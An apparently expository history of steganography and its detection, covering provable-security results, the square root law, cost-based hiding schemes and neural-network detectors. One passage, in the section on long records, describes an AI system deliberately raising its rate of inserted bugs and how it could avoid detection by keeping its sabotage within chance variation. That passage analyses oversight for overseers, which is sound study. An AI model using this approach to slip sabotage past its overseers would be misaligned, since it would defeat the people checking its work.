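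The innocent documents must also be unpredictable. If a prisoner always sends the same greeting, she has no other document to choose. Researchers measure this unpredictability with min-entropy, which is determined by the most probable document. If that document has a probability of 1 in 1,024, the min-entropy is 10 bits. Hopper and colleagues proved that a method designed to work with any source cannot securely hide more bits than the min-entropy of the documents it sends. Unpredictability can build up over a sequence of documents, so a sender whose individual documents are nearly fixed can spread each hidden bit over several of them.

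The hardest requirement is an accurate sampler of innocent documents. The sender has to draw the next document given everything she has already sent, then draw an independent alternative given the same history. Hopper and colleagues called this the weakest point of all their constructions. A person asked for two independent versions of an email will probably write the second with the first in mind, and a real warden could exploit the dependence between them.

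Even if the sampler is inaccurate, the proof guarantees that stego documents are indistinguishable from the sampler's output. But the warden can look for differences between that output and genuine documents, however good the keyed function is. The outcome then depends, as Anderson had argued, on which side has the better model of innocent documents.

Hopper and colleagues showed that no secure design can avoid the need for a sampler. If a secure hiding program runs without outside samples and is given a random key and a random message, it outputs a document that no feasible test can distinguish from an innocent one, so the program is itself a sampler.

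### The number of draws

To send 10 bits per document instead of one, a sender can use a keyed function that assigns every document a 10-bit number, and draw documents until one has the number she wants. Each draw has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so she needs about 1,024 draws on average. To avoid the distortion that spoiled the first proof, her program counts how often each document has come up and gives every repeat a new number. The recipient assumes the document he receives was not a repeat, which is nearly always right if the documents are unpredictable enough.

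Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, proved that no black-box method can do much better. In such a method, the sender can draw innocent documents from a source and knows roughly how unpredictable the source is, but knows nothing else about it. To send w bits per document, she needs at least c × 2^w draws per document, where c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as the system becomes perfectly secure and reliable. Their own methods take about 2^w draws, close to this minimum. The figures below are for a message of 1,000 bits.

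| Bits per document | Draws per document | Proved minimum per document | Documents sent | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 200 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 188 | 100 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 193,000 | 50 | about 52 million |

The proof of the lower bound shows why it is dangerous for a sender to save work by composing a suitable document herself instead of waiting for the source to produce one. Dedić and colleagues constructed sources that produce only certain documents, scattered among all possible ones in a pattern that the sender cannot predict. The warden has a short description of the pattern and can check any document against it. If the source can produce half of all possible documents, a document the sender makes up has at least a 50% chance of giving her away. She is safe only if she sends documents she has drawn from the source, so she has to wait for a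 suitable one.

The lower bound does not apply to a sender who knows enough about the source to calculate the probability of each possible document. She can arrange the documents so that her message selects one directly, without repeated draws. Hopper and colleagues mentioned an early proposal of this kind that used a data compression method called arithmetic coding.

For photographs, nobody had such knowledge, and the black-box methods were far too slow. An ordinary LSB program could hide 262,144 bits in one image of 512 by 512 pixels. To convey the same message at 10 bits per photograph, a sender would need to send about 26,000 photographs chosen from almost 27 million. She could not have a computer generate the photographs either. Dedić and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a sender could obtain photographs of city scenes, but not that she knew an efficient algorithm for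 making them from random numbers. The same was true of prose, since no program of the time could write a convincing letter.

The theorems therefore seemed to have little bearing on practice. Most hiding programs still altered a single existing photograph, and detectors kept finding the alterations. Applying the theorems required a good sampler, which was lacking until language models supplied one for text.

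### The hardness assumptions in 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist, because a computer can quickly check a proposed input by running the function, and so could quickly find one too. Even if P and NP differ, one-way functions might not exist, because they must be hard to reverse for typical inputs, not just the worst ones.

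In October 2026 an AI model refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In their blog, *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported OpenAI's proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. It states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. The new algorithm takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), as Aaronson (2026) noted in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. For a million variables, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 270,000. The running time is still far from feasible, and P versus NP remains open.

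The refutation does not affect the proofs of undetectability, because they depend on one-way functions, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A one-way function only has to resist attacks whose running time is at most some fixed power of the key length. An attack that takes slightly less than exponential time is still far slower than that, so it does not break the function.

The new algorithm also doesn't give the warden a faster way to find a typical key. He could rewrite the search for a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but he would need roughly one variable for every elementary step in computing the keyed function. With 10,000 steps, the running-time formula gives about 2^4,750, again ignoring constants, whereas trying every key takes 2^128. The result matters more for keyed functions so simple that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the key length. For these, finding the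 key can no longer take fully exponential time, so designers who counted on that would need longer keys.

Even a proof that P equals NP would not make all hiding detectable. Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees*, built a version that relies on no hardness assumption. The sender evaluates the keyed function at most twice for each document, so its values need to look random only at those points. A long enough random key can ensure this even against a warden with unlimited computing power. The key has to grow in proportion to the message and, as with a one-time pad, the prisoners can use it only once, so they would have to agree on much more secret material before their arrest. The method needed at least two key bits per message bit, which *Randomness Efficient Steganography* (2009) reduced to about one for long messages. The prisoners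 would still need an accurate sampler.

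## Imperfect hiding is found out as evidence accumulates, 2006 to 2017

Hiders who altered photographs had no accurate sampler, so their stego images always differed a little from covers. They needed to know how much they could hide before the warden could detect the difference. In 1996, Anderson suspected that doubling the number of pixels in an image would not double the amount it could safely hold. He reasoned that the more material the warden sees, the better the warden can estimate its statistics, so the hider has to alter a smaller share of it. He added that the safe rate "might even tend to zero". Filler (2011) quoted this remark in *Imperfect Stegosystems* to introduce a proof that the rate does tend to zero. Researchers call the result the square root law because the number of changes an imperfect hider can safely make grows only with the square root of the space available.

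### Why a larger image safely holds a smaller share

The simplest proof treats an image as a row of independent bits. Suppose 49% of the last bits in photographs from one camera are 1. A hider flips the last bits of 10,000 random pixels in an image of 1 million pixels. About 4,900 change from 1 to 0 and about 5,100 from 0 to 1, so the number of 1s rises by about 200.

The warden counts the 1s. He expects 490,000 in an untouched image, but chance typically moves the count by about 500 in either direction. A surplus of 200 is hard to distinguish from chance, so even the best detector has an error of about 42%.

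If the hider also flips 1% of the bits in a larger image, she is more likely to be caught, because the surplus grows in proportion to the number of pixels while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. To keep her risk constant, she has to keep the surplus at the same fraction of the chance variation.

| Pixels | Chance variation in the count | Surplus of 1s at 1% flipped | Detection error at 1% flipped | Flips that keep the error at 42% |
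|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 | 200 | 42% | 10,000 |
| 4 million | 1,000 | 800 | 34% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 100,000 |

The KL divergence gives the same answer and covers every possible detector. Let p be the probability that an untouched bit is 1, and let b be the share of bits that the hider changes. The probability of a 1 becomes p + bs, where s measures how badly her changes fit the camera. In the example s is 0.02, because flipping every bit would turn 49% into 51%. For small b, the two possible values of a bit contribute to the divergence as follows, in natural logarithms:

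from the 1s: p × ln [p ÷ (p + bs)] ≈ −bs + b²s² ÷ 2p

from the 0s: (1 − p) × ln [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p − bs)] ≈ bs + b²s² ÷ 2(1 − p)

The terms in bs cancel, because every extra 1 is also a missing 0. The remaining terms add up to b²s² ÷ [2p(1 − p)] per pixel. If the hider changes a tenth as many bits, each pixel therefore provides a hundredth as much evidence.

Divergence adds up over independent pixels, so the total for n of them is n × b²s² ÷ [2p(1 − p)]. By Cachin's theorem, this total limits how well any detector can perform. It stays constant only if n × b² does, so the hider must shrink b in proportion to 1/√n. The number of changes, n × b, then grows in proportion to √n.

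If the number of changes the sender makes grows faster than √n, the warden can eventually make both his false-alarm rate and his miss rate as low as he likes. If it grows more slowly, even the best detector ends up little better than guessing.

### The message can grow slightly faster than the changes

The law limits the number of changes, but each change can carry more than one bit. F5's matrix encoding already stored part of the message in the choice of which coefficient to change. A larger image has more coefficients to choose from, so each change can carry more bits.

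There are about 2^80,800 ways to choose which 10,000 of 1 million pixels to change, so with the best possible coding the changes can carry about 80,800 bits, or 8.1 bits each. In an image of 100 million pixels, 100,000 changes can carry about 1.14 million bits, or 11.4 bits each. The number of bits per change grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels, n, so the safe payload grows like √n × log n. An image 100 times larger holds about 14 times as much, instead of the 10 times that the square root alone would give. The payload per pixel still falls, from 0.081 bits to 0.011.

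The choice of pixels also has to be unpredictable to the warden. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) pointed out that the square root law holds only if the secret key grows at least in proportion to the payload. With a much shorter key, a warden with unlimited computing power could examine each set of positions the key might select and look for the surplus only there.

### Adding up weak evidence from many images

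The law began as a result about collections of images. *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2006) describes a criminal who hides small pieces of a secret file in many of the pictures on his computer. The authorities seize the computer and run a detector on every picture. Some positive results will be false alarms, so they must combine the results into one verdict on the whole collection. Ker called this pooled steganalysis.

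The simplest way is to count positive readings. Ker assumed a detector that estimates how full each picture is, as RS analysis does. For an empty picture, the estimate is above zero about as often as below, so 1,000 empty pictures give about 500 positive readings, with a chance variation of about 16. If the criminal fills 1% of the capacity of every picture, a reading is positive about 79% of the time, given the size and spread of errors that Ker found typical of LSB detectors. One positive reading is weak evidence, but 790 out of 1,000 is about 290 more than an innocent owner's pictures would be expected to give, which is about 18 times the chance variation.

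The criminal can defeat this count by filling 10 pictures completely and leaving the other 990 empty. The total payload is the same, but the expected number of positive readings is only about 505. However, a warden who looks at the size of the readings and not just their sign would easily notice 10 readings near 100%. A warden who averages the readings gets about 1% in both cases, so neither plan gives the criminal an advantage against him. Ker also analysed a more complex test that estimates both how many pictures carry data and how full they are. He compared the methods in tens of millions of simulated attacks and found that spreading a message over every available picture was often a mistake.

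If the detector occasionally makes very large errors, averaging still accumulates evidence, but more slowly. Normally, four times as many pictures halve the average's typical error. Ker found that some detectors' errors were so widely spread that their variance might be infinite. In one such case, where the chance of an error larger than x falls like 1/x^1.5, halving the average's typical error takes eight times as many pictures.

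Ker conjectured in the 2006 paper that the safe payload of a collection grows with the square root of the number of covers, and he proved it in 2007. If the total payload grows faster than that, some pooled detector comes arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. If it grows more slowly, a hider who spreads it equally can push every pooled detector arbitrarily close to guessing. For example, if 1,000 bits are safe in 100 photographs, a hider who keeps sending 10 bits in each photograph will eventually be caught, because only 10,000 bits are safe in 10,000 photographs, an average of 1 bit each.

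Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, noted that the proof assumes the covers are all statistically alike and both sides know how many there are. The warden must also find a good way to pool his evidence, which the theorem does not provide. By 2010, Ker had concluded that neither side has a single best fixed plan, since the best way to spread a message depends on how the warden pools his evidence, and the best way to pool depends on how the message is spread. He noted that researchers did not yet have good pooling methods.

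### Tests on photographs

A single image can be treated as a collection of small blocks, which suggests that the law should apply to it too. But Ker's proof assumed independent covers, and neighbouring blocks of a photograph resemble each other. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) therefore tested the prediction directly in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*. They varied image size and payload, using four detectors and three hiding methods that covered both pixel values and JPEG coefficients.

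In one of the JPEG tests, the researchers used F5's way of changing coefficients. For each image size, they searched for the largest payloads that left the detector with errors of 10% and 25%. If payload grows as a power of image size, a graph with logarithmic scales shows a straight line whose slope is that power. The slope would be 1 if payload grew in proportion to image size, and 0.5 under the square root law. The fitted slopes were 0.53 and 0.54. At a slope of 0.53, an image ten times larger can hold about 3.4 times as much payload for the same detector error.

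*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for covers in which each pixel's value depends on the one before it. The proof's detector counts how often a particular pair of values occurs side by side, such as 100 followed by 101. If hiding makes that pair more or less common, the expected count shifts in proportion to the number of changes. Pixels far apart are almost independent, so the chance variation in the count still grows only with the square root of the image size, as in the row of independent bits. The proof assumes that the hider changes each pixel independently of the others, which was true of most hiding programs then in use.

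Vlasov, then a student at Oxford, repeated the 2008 experiments with newer tools on both sides. The new detector used 22,510 measurements per image, compared with 274 in 2008. Vlasov hid messages in two sets of nearly 10,000 photographs each, cropped to several sizes, and let the payload grow with image size in four different ways:

| Payload | Detection as images grow |
|---|---|
| The same for every image | Becomes less accurate |
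| Proportional to √N, where N is the number of pixels | Stays roughly constant |
| Proportional to √N × log N | Stays closer to constant |
| Proportional to N | Becomes more accurate |

The pattern had therefore held through eleven years of improvement in both hiding and detection. The third rule fit slightly better, which matches the theory of efficient coding. Vlasov ran the detector only once for each combination of image set, size and payload, so small differences between the two middle rules may be due to chance.

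The law is a poor guide to any particular photograph, because image content matters as well as size. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) points out that a uniform image is much less secure than one with a lot of texture. A large picture of a clear sky may safely hold less hidden data than a small picture of a forest. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* found the expected growth in real images when the images were cropped so that small and large versions had the same mix of safe and risky places to hide data.

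### Hiders who escape the law

If a hider matches the cover distribution exactly, s is 0, so no evidence accumulates and she can hide data at a constant rate forever. For example, if a camera produced independent last bits that were 1 exactly half the time, flipping any of them at random would leave no trace. An image 100 times larger could then safely hold 100 times as much data, instead of the 10 or 14 times in the earlier example. Ker asked how anyone could know that a real system had achieved an exact match.

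A close match helps the hider too, but doesn't remove the square root law. If she reduces s to a tenth, she can make ten times as many changes in the same image at the same risk. If she keeps her rate constant, the warden needs 100 times as many pixels to collect the same evidence. He will eventually detect her if she keeps sending, but she may finish long before then.

The hider can also use the growing supply of covers to improve her imitation. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) describes hiding methods that achieve a constant rate this way, with the hider learning more about the cover's statistics as the cover grows. More evidence helps the warden only as long as the hider's errors don't shrink fast enough to cancel its effect.

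A hider can also do better by exploiting weaknesses in the warden's detector. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, studied a hider who runs a detector on her own images and puts most of the message in the images where it responds least. When the warden uses the same detector, her safe payload grows roughly as n^0.85, where n is the number of images, in collections of up to 16,000. At that rate, a collection 100 times larger can safely hold about 50 times as much. This is probably because hidden data hardly affects the detector's output for some images, and a larger collection contains more of them. If the two sides use different detectors, the payload generally grows more slowly, whichever side has the better one. These results are for particular detectors and don't show how well the best possible detector would do.

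### When a long record helps the verifier

The warden in the camera example knew that exactly 49% of last bits should be 1. Suppose he had known only that the share should be between 48% and 50%. The hider moves the share from 49% to 49.02% by flipping 1% of the bits. The warden could measure the new share more precisely by counting more bits, but he could never tell whether the camera or the hider was responsible for it.

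*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) proved a result of this kind for messages hidden in the noise of a communication line. A warden, whose reception is worse than the recipient's, tries to tell whether the sender is transmitting. The sender can hide only about √n bits in n uses of the line if everyone knows the noise level exactly, but an amount proportional to n if they know only its range. Wardens who examine photographs have a similar problem, known as cover-source mismatch, when the images come from unfamiliar cameras.

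An overseer of an AI system can also accumulate evidence. Suppose honest systems leave a certain kind of bug in 10% of the programs they write, and one system deliberately raises its rate to 11%. No single program would reveal this, but over 8,100 programs the system would produce about 81 extra bugs, three times the standard deviation of 27. The overseer need not program as well as the system, but must be able to recognise the bug and know the honest rate accurately. If the honest rate could be anywhere from 9% to 12%, the count alone could not show that the system had raised its rate, however many programs the overseer checked.

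The departures also have to be repeated, since evidence from a single act of sabotage can't accumulate, and the overseer has to attribute them to the same system. Repeated sabotage can still continue if the system sabotages less often as its record grows. It could keep the number of deliberate bugs equal to the chance variation in the number of bugs, adding about 27 in the first 8,100 programs and 270 in the first 810,000. The rate would fall from one program in 300 to one in 3,000, but the total would keep rising. That may be tolerable if each bug takes an hour to fix. But if a single bug could cause a disaster, the overseer has to catch it in the program where it occurs, before he has a record to rely on.

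## Trained detectors against content-adaptive hiding, 2010 to 2020

Under the square root law, the amount a hider can safely send depends on how badly her changes fit the cover source. Early programs scattered their changes at random, so as many fell on a clear sky as on an equal area of grass. A changed pixel stands out in the sky, where its neighbours predict its value almost exactly, but not in grass, where brightness varies from pixel to pixel. From 2010, the leading programs put nearly all their changes in textured areas such as grass, an approach called content-adaptive steganography. Over the same decade, researchers replaced hand-designed tests such as RS analysis with classifiers trained on thousands of example images.

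### Giving each pixel a cost

Most content-adaptive programs work in two steps. The program first gives each pixel a score meant to reflect how easily a detector would notice a change there. Many different sets of changes can carry the same message, so the program then looks for the set with the lowest total score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to a framework published in 2007.

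F5's matrix encoding, which stores two message bits in three values, can illustrate this choice. If both bits are wrong, F5 changes value 3, but changing values 1 and 2 would also correct both. Suppose value 3 is a sky pixel with a cost of 8, and values 1 and 2 are grass pixels with a cost of 1 each. Changing the two grass pixels then has a total cost of 2 instead of 8. The recipient reads the message the same way whichever pixels changed, so he doesn't need to know the costs.

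Groups of three offer few alternatives. Filler helped develop syndrome-trellis codes, in which each message bit depends on many pixels and neighbouring bits share some of them. The program works through the image pixel by pixel. For each possible state of the unfinished message bits, it keeps only the set of changes with the least distortion so far. A typical setting has 1,024 such states. The total distortion comes close to the theoretical minimum.

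At that minimum, a program that can raise or lower a pixel by 1 does each with probability

p = e^(−λρ) ÷ [1 + 2e^(−λρ)],

where ρ is the pixel's cost and λ depends on the message length. A longer message requires a smaller λ, which pushes more changes into costly areas. When λ is 1, a grass pixel with a cost of 1 changes 42% of the time, and a sky pixel with a cost of 8 changes about once in 1,500 times. An image that is one quarter grass and three quarters sky can then carry about 0.36 bits per pixel, with 98% of the message in the grass. About 11% of all pixels change.

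### HUGO and the BOSS contest

In 2010, Tomáš Pevný, Tomáš Filler and Patrick Bas introduced HUGO, the first program to use this framework for content-adaptive hiding. They based its costs on the statistics that detectors already used. SPAM, a leading detector for LSB matching, measured how often particular differences between adjacent pixels followed one another. It used three successive differences, each between −3 and 3, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. Separate figures for straight and diagonal directions doubled this to 686 features, or measurements per image.

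HUGO scores each pixel by how much changing it would disturb counts of this kind. It gives more weight to combinations that are common in photographs, which come mostly from smooth areas. Protecting only the 686 features would have left HUGO open to the kind of attack that broke OutGuess, so its designers included a much wider range of differences. *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography* describes a model with more than 10 million dimensions. A hider can use such a large model because she only has to compare an image before and after a change. A detector has to learn from examples how each measurement normally varies, which becomes harder as the number of measurements grows. On a standard set of photographs, HUGO could hide messages seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of security.

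HUGO's designers then organised a contest to break it, called BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), which ran from September 2010 to January 2011. Entrants had the hiding program and a large collection of photographs for training. They had to identify which of 1,000 test images contained hidden messages, as about half did. The payload was 0.4 bits per pixel, or about 13 kilobytes in a 512 by 512 pixel image.

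The winning team, Jessica Fridrich, Jan Kodovský, Vojtěch Holub and Miroslav Goljan, classified about 80% of the images correctly and described the contest in *Breaking HUGO* (2011). They used about 25,000 features per image, far more than earlier detectors. In *Steganalysis in high dimensions* (2011), Kodovský and Fridrich explained that detectors needed many more features because HUGO's model had about 10 million dimensions, while two recent detectors used only 686 and 1,234 features.

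### Rich models combine thousands of weak signals

In 2012, Fridrich and Kodovský published the spatial rich model, a general-purpose detector built on the same idea. It first removes most of the picture's content by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and keeping only the prediction error, called the residual.

In a row of pixels with the values 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108, predicting each pixel as the average of its left and right neighbours gives the three middle pixels a residual of 0. Changing 104 to 105 produces a recognisable pattern, with a residual of 1 at that pixel and −0.5 at the pixels on either side. In grass, the residuals are already large and irregular, so the same pattern is much harder to find.

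The model rounds the residuals, limits them to between −2 and 2, and counts how often each combination of four adjacent residuals occurs. With five possible values, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, some of which are mirror images of each other and can share a count. The model repeats this procedure with many different ways of predicting a pixel, for a total of 34,671 features.

A classifier with this many features and only a few thousand training images can easily mistake chance patterns for signs of hidden data. The winning team had therefore developed an ensemble classifier, which takes the majority vote of many simple classifiers that each use a random selection of the features. Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub, at Binghamton University, argued that because the ensemble took little computation to train, it was practical to use both more features and more training images, which appeared necessary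 for detecting modern hiding methods. But Fridrich and Kodovský found that adding features to the rich model eventually did little to improve detection.

A single overlooked statistic had been enough to detect messages hidden by OutGuess or F5, but the winning detector against HUGO had to combine thousands of measurements, most of them nearly useless on their own.

The warden can also estimate from the suspect image where a content-adaptive program most likely made changes, because he knows the program and changing pixels by 1 hardly alters the scores it uses to choose them. Later versions of the rich model gave those areas more weight.

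Hiders responded with better ways to set the cost of changing each pixel. WOW (2012) runs filters over the image in several directions and assigns a high cost wherever any one of them can predict the pixel well. A clean edge is unpredictable across its width but predictable along its length, so WOW avoids it. S-UNIWARD (2014) sets the cost of a change by adding up the relative changes it would make to the outputs of similar filters. HILL (2014) smooths the costs, which concentrates the changes more in textured regions. In one example from Luo and colleagues, S-UNIWARD changes 7.65% of an image's pixels to hide 0.4 bits per pixel, while plain LSB replacement would change about 20%.

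### Networks that learn their own filters

A neural network detector consists of layers of filters. During training, the network processes covers and stego images, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in the filters to reduce the network's errors. With a rich model, people choose the measurements and training determines only how to combine them, whereas training a network can determine both.

The first such detector, in 2014, only matched SPAM. Couchot, Couturier and Salomon (2016), in *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain*, described Xu-Net as the first network to compete with rich models. They used a criterion to choose the better detector for each image, Xu-Net or a rich model, and this worked better than using either alone. This suggests that the two detectors made different mistakes.

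Networks struggled because the hidden signal is weak. Hiding a message changes a pixel by one brightness level, while the picture's content can make brightness vary by dozens of levels. Early networks therefore still relied on filters from rich models to compute residuals. Xu-Net's first layer was one fixed filter of this kind, and Ye-Net (2017) began with 30 that training could adjust.

*Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019) described SRNet, a detector that needed no hand-made filters. An ordinary image-recognition network averages neighbouring values early on to shrink the image, since it doesn't need every pixel to recognise a cat. In steganalysis, this averaging makes changes of +1 and −1 cancel out. SRNet avoids it in the first seven of its twelve stages, which learn to extract residuals at full resolution. The later stages shrink the results and learn which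 patterns indicate a message. The largest reported gains were on JPEG images. Detection improved further when the network was also given a map of where changes were likely.

SRNet still depended on human knowledge of hiding, because its designers had to know not to average too early. Training also needed care. One team that used SRNet in ALASKA, a later detection contest, reported in *Modern Steganalysis* that it first trained the network on messages twice the intended length, then on messages of the intended length. If a hiding program uses the same key for every training and test image, changes tend to fall in the same positions, and a network can learn those positions instead of signs of hiding. *CIS-Net* (2019) used a version of the hiding software that avoided this problem.

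### How far detection improved

The table gives detection errors at 0.4 bits per pixel. The WOW and S-UNIWARD columns each show how one hiding scheme fared against successive detectors. The last column pairs a recent hiding scheme with one of the best detectors of the time.

| Year | New detector | WOW (2012) | S-UNIWARD (2014) | Recent scheme against a leading detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | BOSS winners | – | – | HUGO: about 20%* |
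| 2012 | Rich model with ensemble | 25.5% | 24.7% | WOW: 25.5% |
| 2014 | None (rich model still in use) | 25.5% | 24.7% | S-UNIWARD: 24.7% |
| 2016 | Xu-Net | 20.7% | 27.2% | MiPOD: 16%* |
| 2017 | Ye-Net | 23.2% | 31.2% | – |
| 2018 | Yedroudj-Net | 14.1% | 22.8% | – |
| 2019 | SRNet | 10.5% | 11.4% | HILL: 15.7% |

All the figures except the one for HUGO come from tests on BOSSbase, a set of 10,000 greyscale photographs created for the BOSS contest. *Yedrouj-Net* (2018) tested the detectors from the rich model through Yedroudj-Net on the same images. The SRNet figures come from Wizwand's *Image Steganalysis on BOSSBase 1.01 (test)*, in results dated December 2025. The starred figures come from tests under other conditions and are not directly comparable. The starred figure for MiPOD, another content-adaptive scheme, is from Couchot and colleagues' combined detector. That detector's error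 on S-UNIWARD was 16%, well below Yedroudj-Net's 22.8% two years later, so differences between tests can outweigh several years of progress.

Other results for SRNet are similar to those in the table. According to *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, SRNet's designers reported 89.77% accuracy on S-UNIWARD at this payload, an error of 10.2%, and an independent version had an error of 10.6%. At 0.2 bits per pixel, *Stegomalware* (2021) lists SRNet errors of 16% for WOW, 20% for S-UNIWARD and 23% for HILL, about two to three points lower than Wizwand's figures. A gap of two to three points between detectors is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless both results come from the same test.

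The improvement on WOW was much larger, with the error falling from 25.5% to 10.5%. Progress on S-UNIWARD was less steady. Xu-Net and Ye-Net both did worse than the rich model, and Yedroudj-Net was less than two points better, but SRNet roughly halved the error. A warden who had kept S-UNIWARD images from 2014 could therefore recheck them in 2019 with far fewer mistakes.

Larger training sets probably account for part of this improvement. Yedroudj-Net's error on WOW at 0.2 bits per pixel was 27.8% when trained on BOSSbase images alone. Adding 10,000 photographs from another collection reduced it to 23.7%, and adding rotated and flipped copies reduced it to 20.8%, with no change to the network. Ye-Net's error fell from 33.1% to 26.1% with the extra photographs, so a lack of data may partly explain its poor result in the table. *Yedrouj-Net* also warns that Ye-Net is sensitive to a setting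 that controls how fast it learns, and that a bad initial value can stop it from learning at all.

Detection improved against newer schemes too, but by less. In 2012 the rich model had an error of 25.5% on WOW, then the newest scheme. In 2019 SRNet's error on HILL was 15.7%, about five points higher than on WOW. HILL's improvements over WOW had therefore offset about a third of the detectors' gains. But HILL was five years old by then, and the comparison leaves out hiding programs that were themselves neural networks. Luo and colleagues report that one of these, UT-GAN (2019), was more secure than S-UNIWARD.

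We can also express these results as the payload a hider could send at a fixed level of risk. A WOW user in 2012 could send 0.4 bits per pixel and leave the rich model with an error of about 25%. To leave SRNet with the same error, she would have had to cut her payload to about 0.11 bits per pixel, or switch to HILL and send about 0.21. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, her payload would have fallen from about 3,300 bytes to about 900 with WOW or 1,700 with HILL. Detectors had roughly halved what a hider could send at this risk, even if she switched to the best of these schemes, but hiding was still possible.

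Even these comparisons cover only one set of photographs, BOSSbase. Researchers designed hiding schemes using it and then tested them on it. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) warned that this can produce schemes that suit BOSSbase very well but are far from optimal for other images. BOSSbase images are also shrunk from larger photographs, and Luo and colleagues point out that shrinking leaves traces that affect how secure the hiding is.

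### What the detectors cost

The successful detectors needed much more computing than the hiders they caught. Luo and colleagues compare the sizes of several networks, and give the number of arithmetic operations each needs:

| Detector | Adjustable numbers | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu-Net | 30,000 | 0.16 |
| Ye-Net | 110,000 | 3.87 |
| Yedroudj-Net | 540,000 | 6.63 |
| SRNet | 4.78 million | 12.10 |

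SRNet has about 160 times as many parameters as Xu-Net and needs about 75 times as many operations. HILL uses three small filters to estimate how detectable a change to each pixel would be, which takes about 16 million multiplications for a 256 by 256 pixel image. Embedding the message with a 1,024-state syndrome-trellis code adds roughly 130 million simple steps. In total, hiding a message with HILL takes about one eightieth as much computing as checking the image with SRNet.

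Training widens the gap. Suppose a warden trains SRNet on 100,000 images, going through the set 100 times. If a training step takes about three times as much work as a check, the total is about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, enough to hide messages with HILL in more than two billion images. The warden does this work only once, but it still limited researchers. *Efficient feature learning and multi-size image steganalysis based on CNN* (2018) used a single graphics card and images of 256 by 256 pixels, because full-size images would have taken more computing power and time than were available.

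CALPA-Net, a compressed network that Luo and colleagues describe, performs about as well as the much larger network it came from. It has about 70,000 parameters and needs 3.94 billion operations, a third as many as SRNet. The large network is therefore needed mainly to learn which features to detect. A warden with modest equipment could use the compressed detector if somebody else had done the training.

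Hiders also needed less data. HILL works on a single photograph without any training, and Filler tuned one set of costs with only 80 photographs, while detectors needed thousands of pairs of cover and stego images. Later hiding methods lost part of this advantage. USGS (2022) uses a detector network to adjust its costs and takes about 391 billion operations, more than 30 times as many as SRNet.

The same people often designed both the detectors and the hiding methods, so the detectors' designers were no less skilled than the hiders. Pevný worked on both SPAM and HUGO. Fridrich's group won the BOSS contest and developed the rich model and SRNet, but it also designed WOW and S-UNIWARD.

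In these experiments, the warden knew almost everything except the key and the original photograph. He had the hiding program, usually knew the payload, and could train on covers from the same collection as the suspect images. He could also run the program himself to produce as many correctly labelled stego images as he wanted.

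## Detectors outside the laboratory and hiders optimised against them, 2013 to 2026

Most of the tests described so far took place under conditions that favoured the detector. In the 2013 position paper *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, Andrew Ker and seven colleagues conceded that this was true of most published results, including their own.

A real investigator may not know the hiding program, the length of the messages or the source of the covers. Stego files are also likely to be rare, so the investigator needs a much lower false-alarm rate than would be adequate in a test on equal numbers of covers and stego images.

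Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than one cover in a million, the warden would have to run it on about 3 million covers without a false alarm. No false alarms on all 10,000 BOSSbase photographs would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300, and only for photographs like those in BOSSbase.

### Photographs from an unfamiliar source

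Cover-source mismatch can make a detector much less accurate. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues measured the loss in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* (2022). They developed photographs from five cameras with the same software and settings. For each camera, they made 10,000 small greyscale JPEG covers and used J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of S-UNIWARD, to make 10,000 stego images. They then trained a separate copy of EfficientNet, a network originally designed to recognise objects, on 70% of each camera's images and tested it on the rest.

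The table gives the detection errors for two of the cameras.

| Training images | Tested on Nikon D610 | Tested on Canon EOS 500D |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon D610 | 1.6% | 44.3% |
| Canon EOS 500D | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Equal mix of all five cameras | 2.5% | 20.4% |

The detector trained on Nikon images was almost perfect on the Nikon and little better than guessing on the Canon. This is partly because the Canon photographs, taken at a high light-sensitivity setting, are harder for any detector. Even a detector trained on Canon images had an error of 16.8% on them, so the mismatch between cameras accounts for the other 27.5 points of the Nikon-trained detector's error. Training on the mix removed about 24 of those points, although the mixed set was no larger than the others and only a fifth of it came from the Canon. However, the mix included the Canon, so this result does not show how well the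 detector would do on a sixth camera outside the mix.

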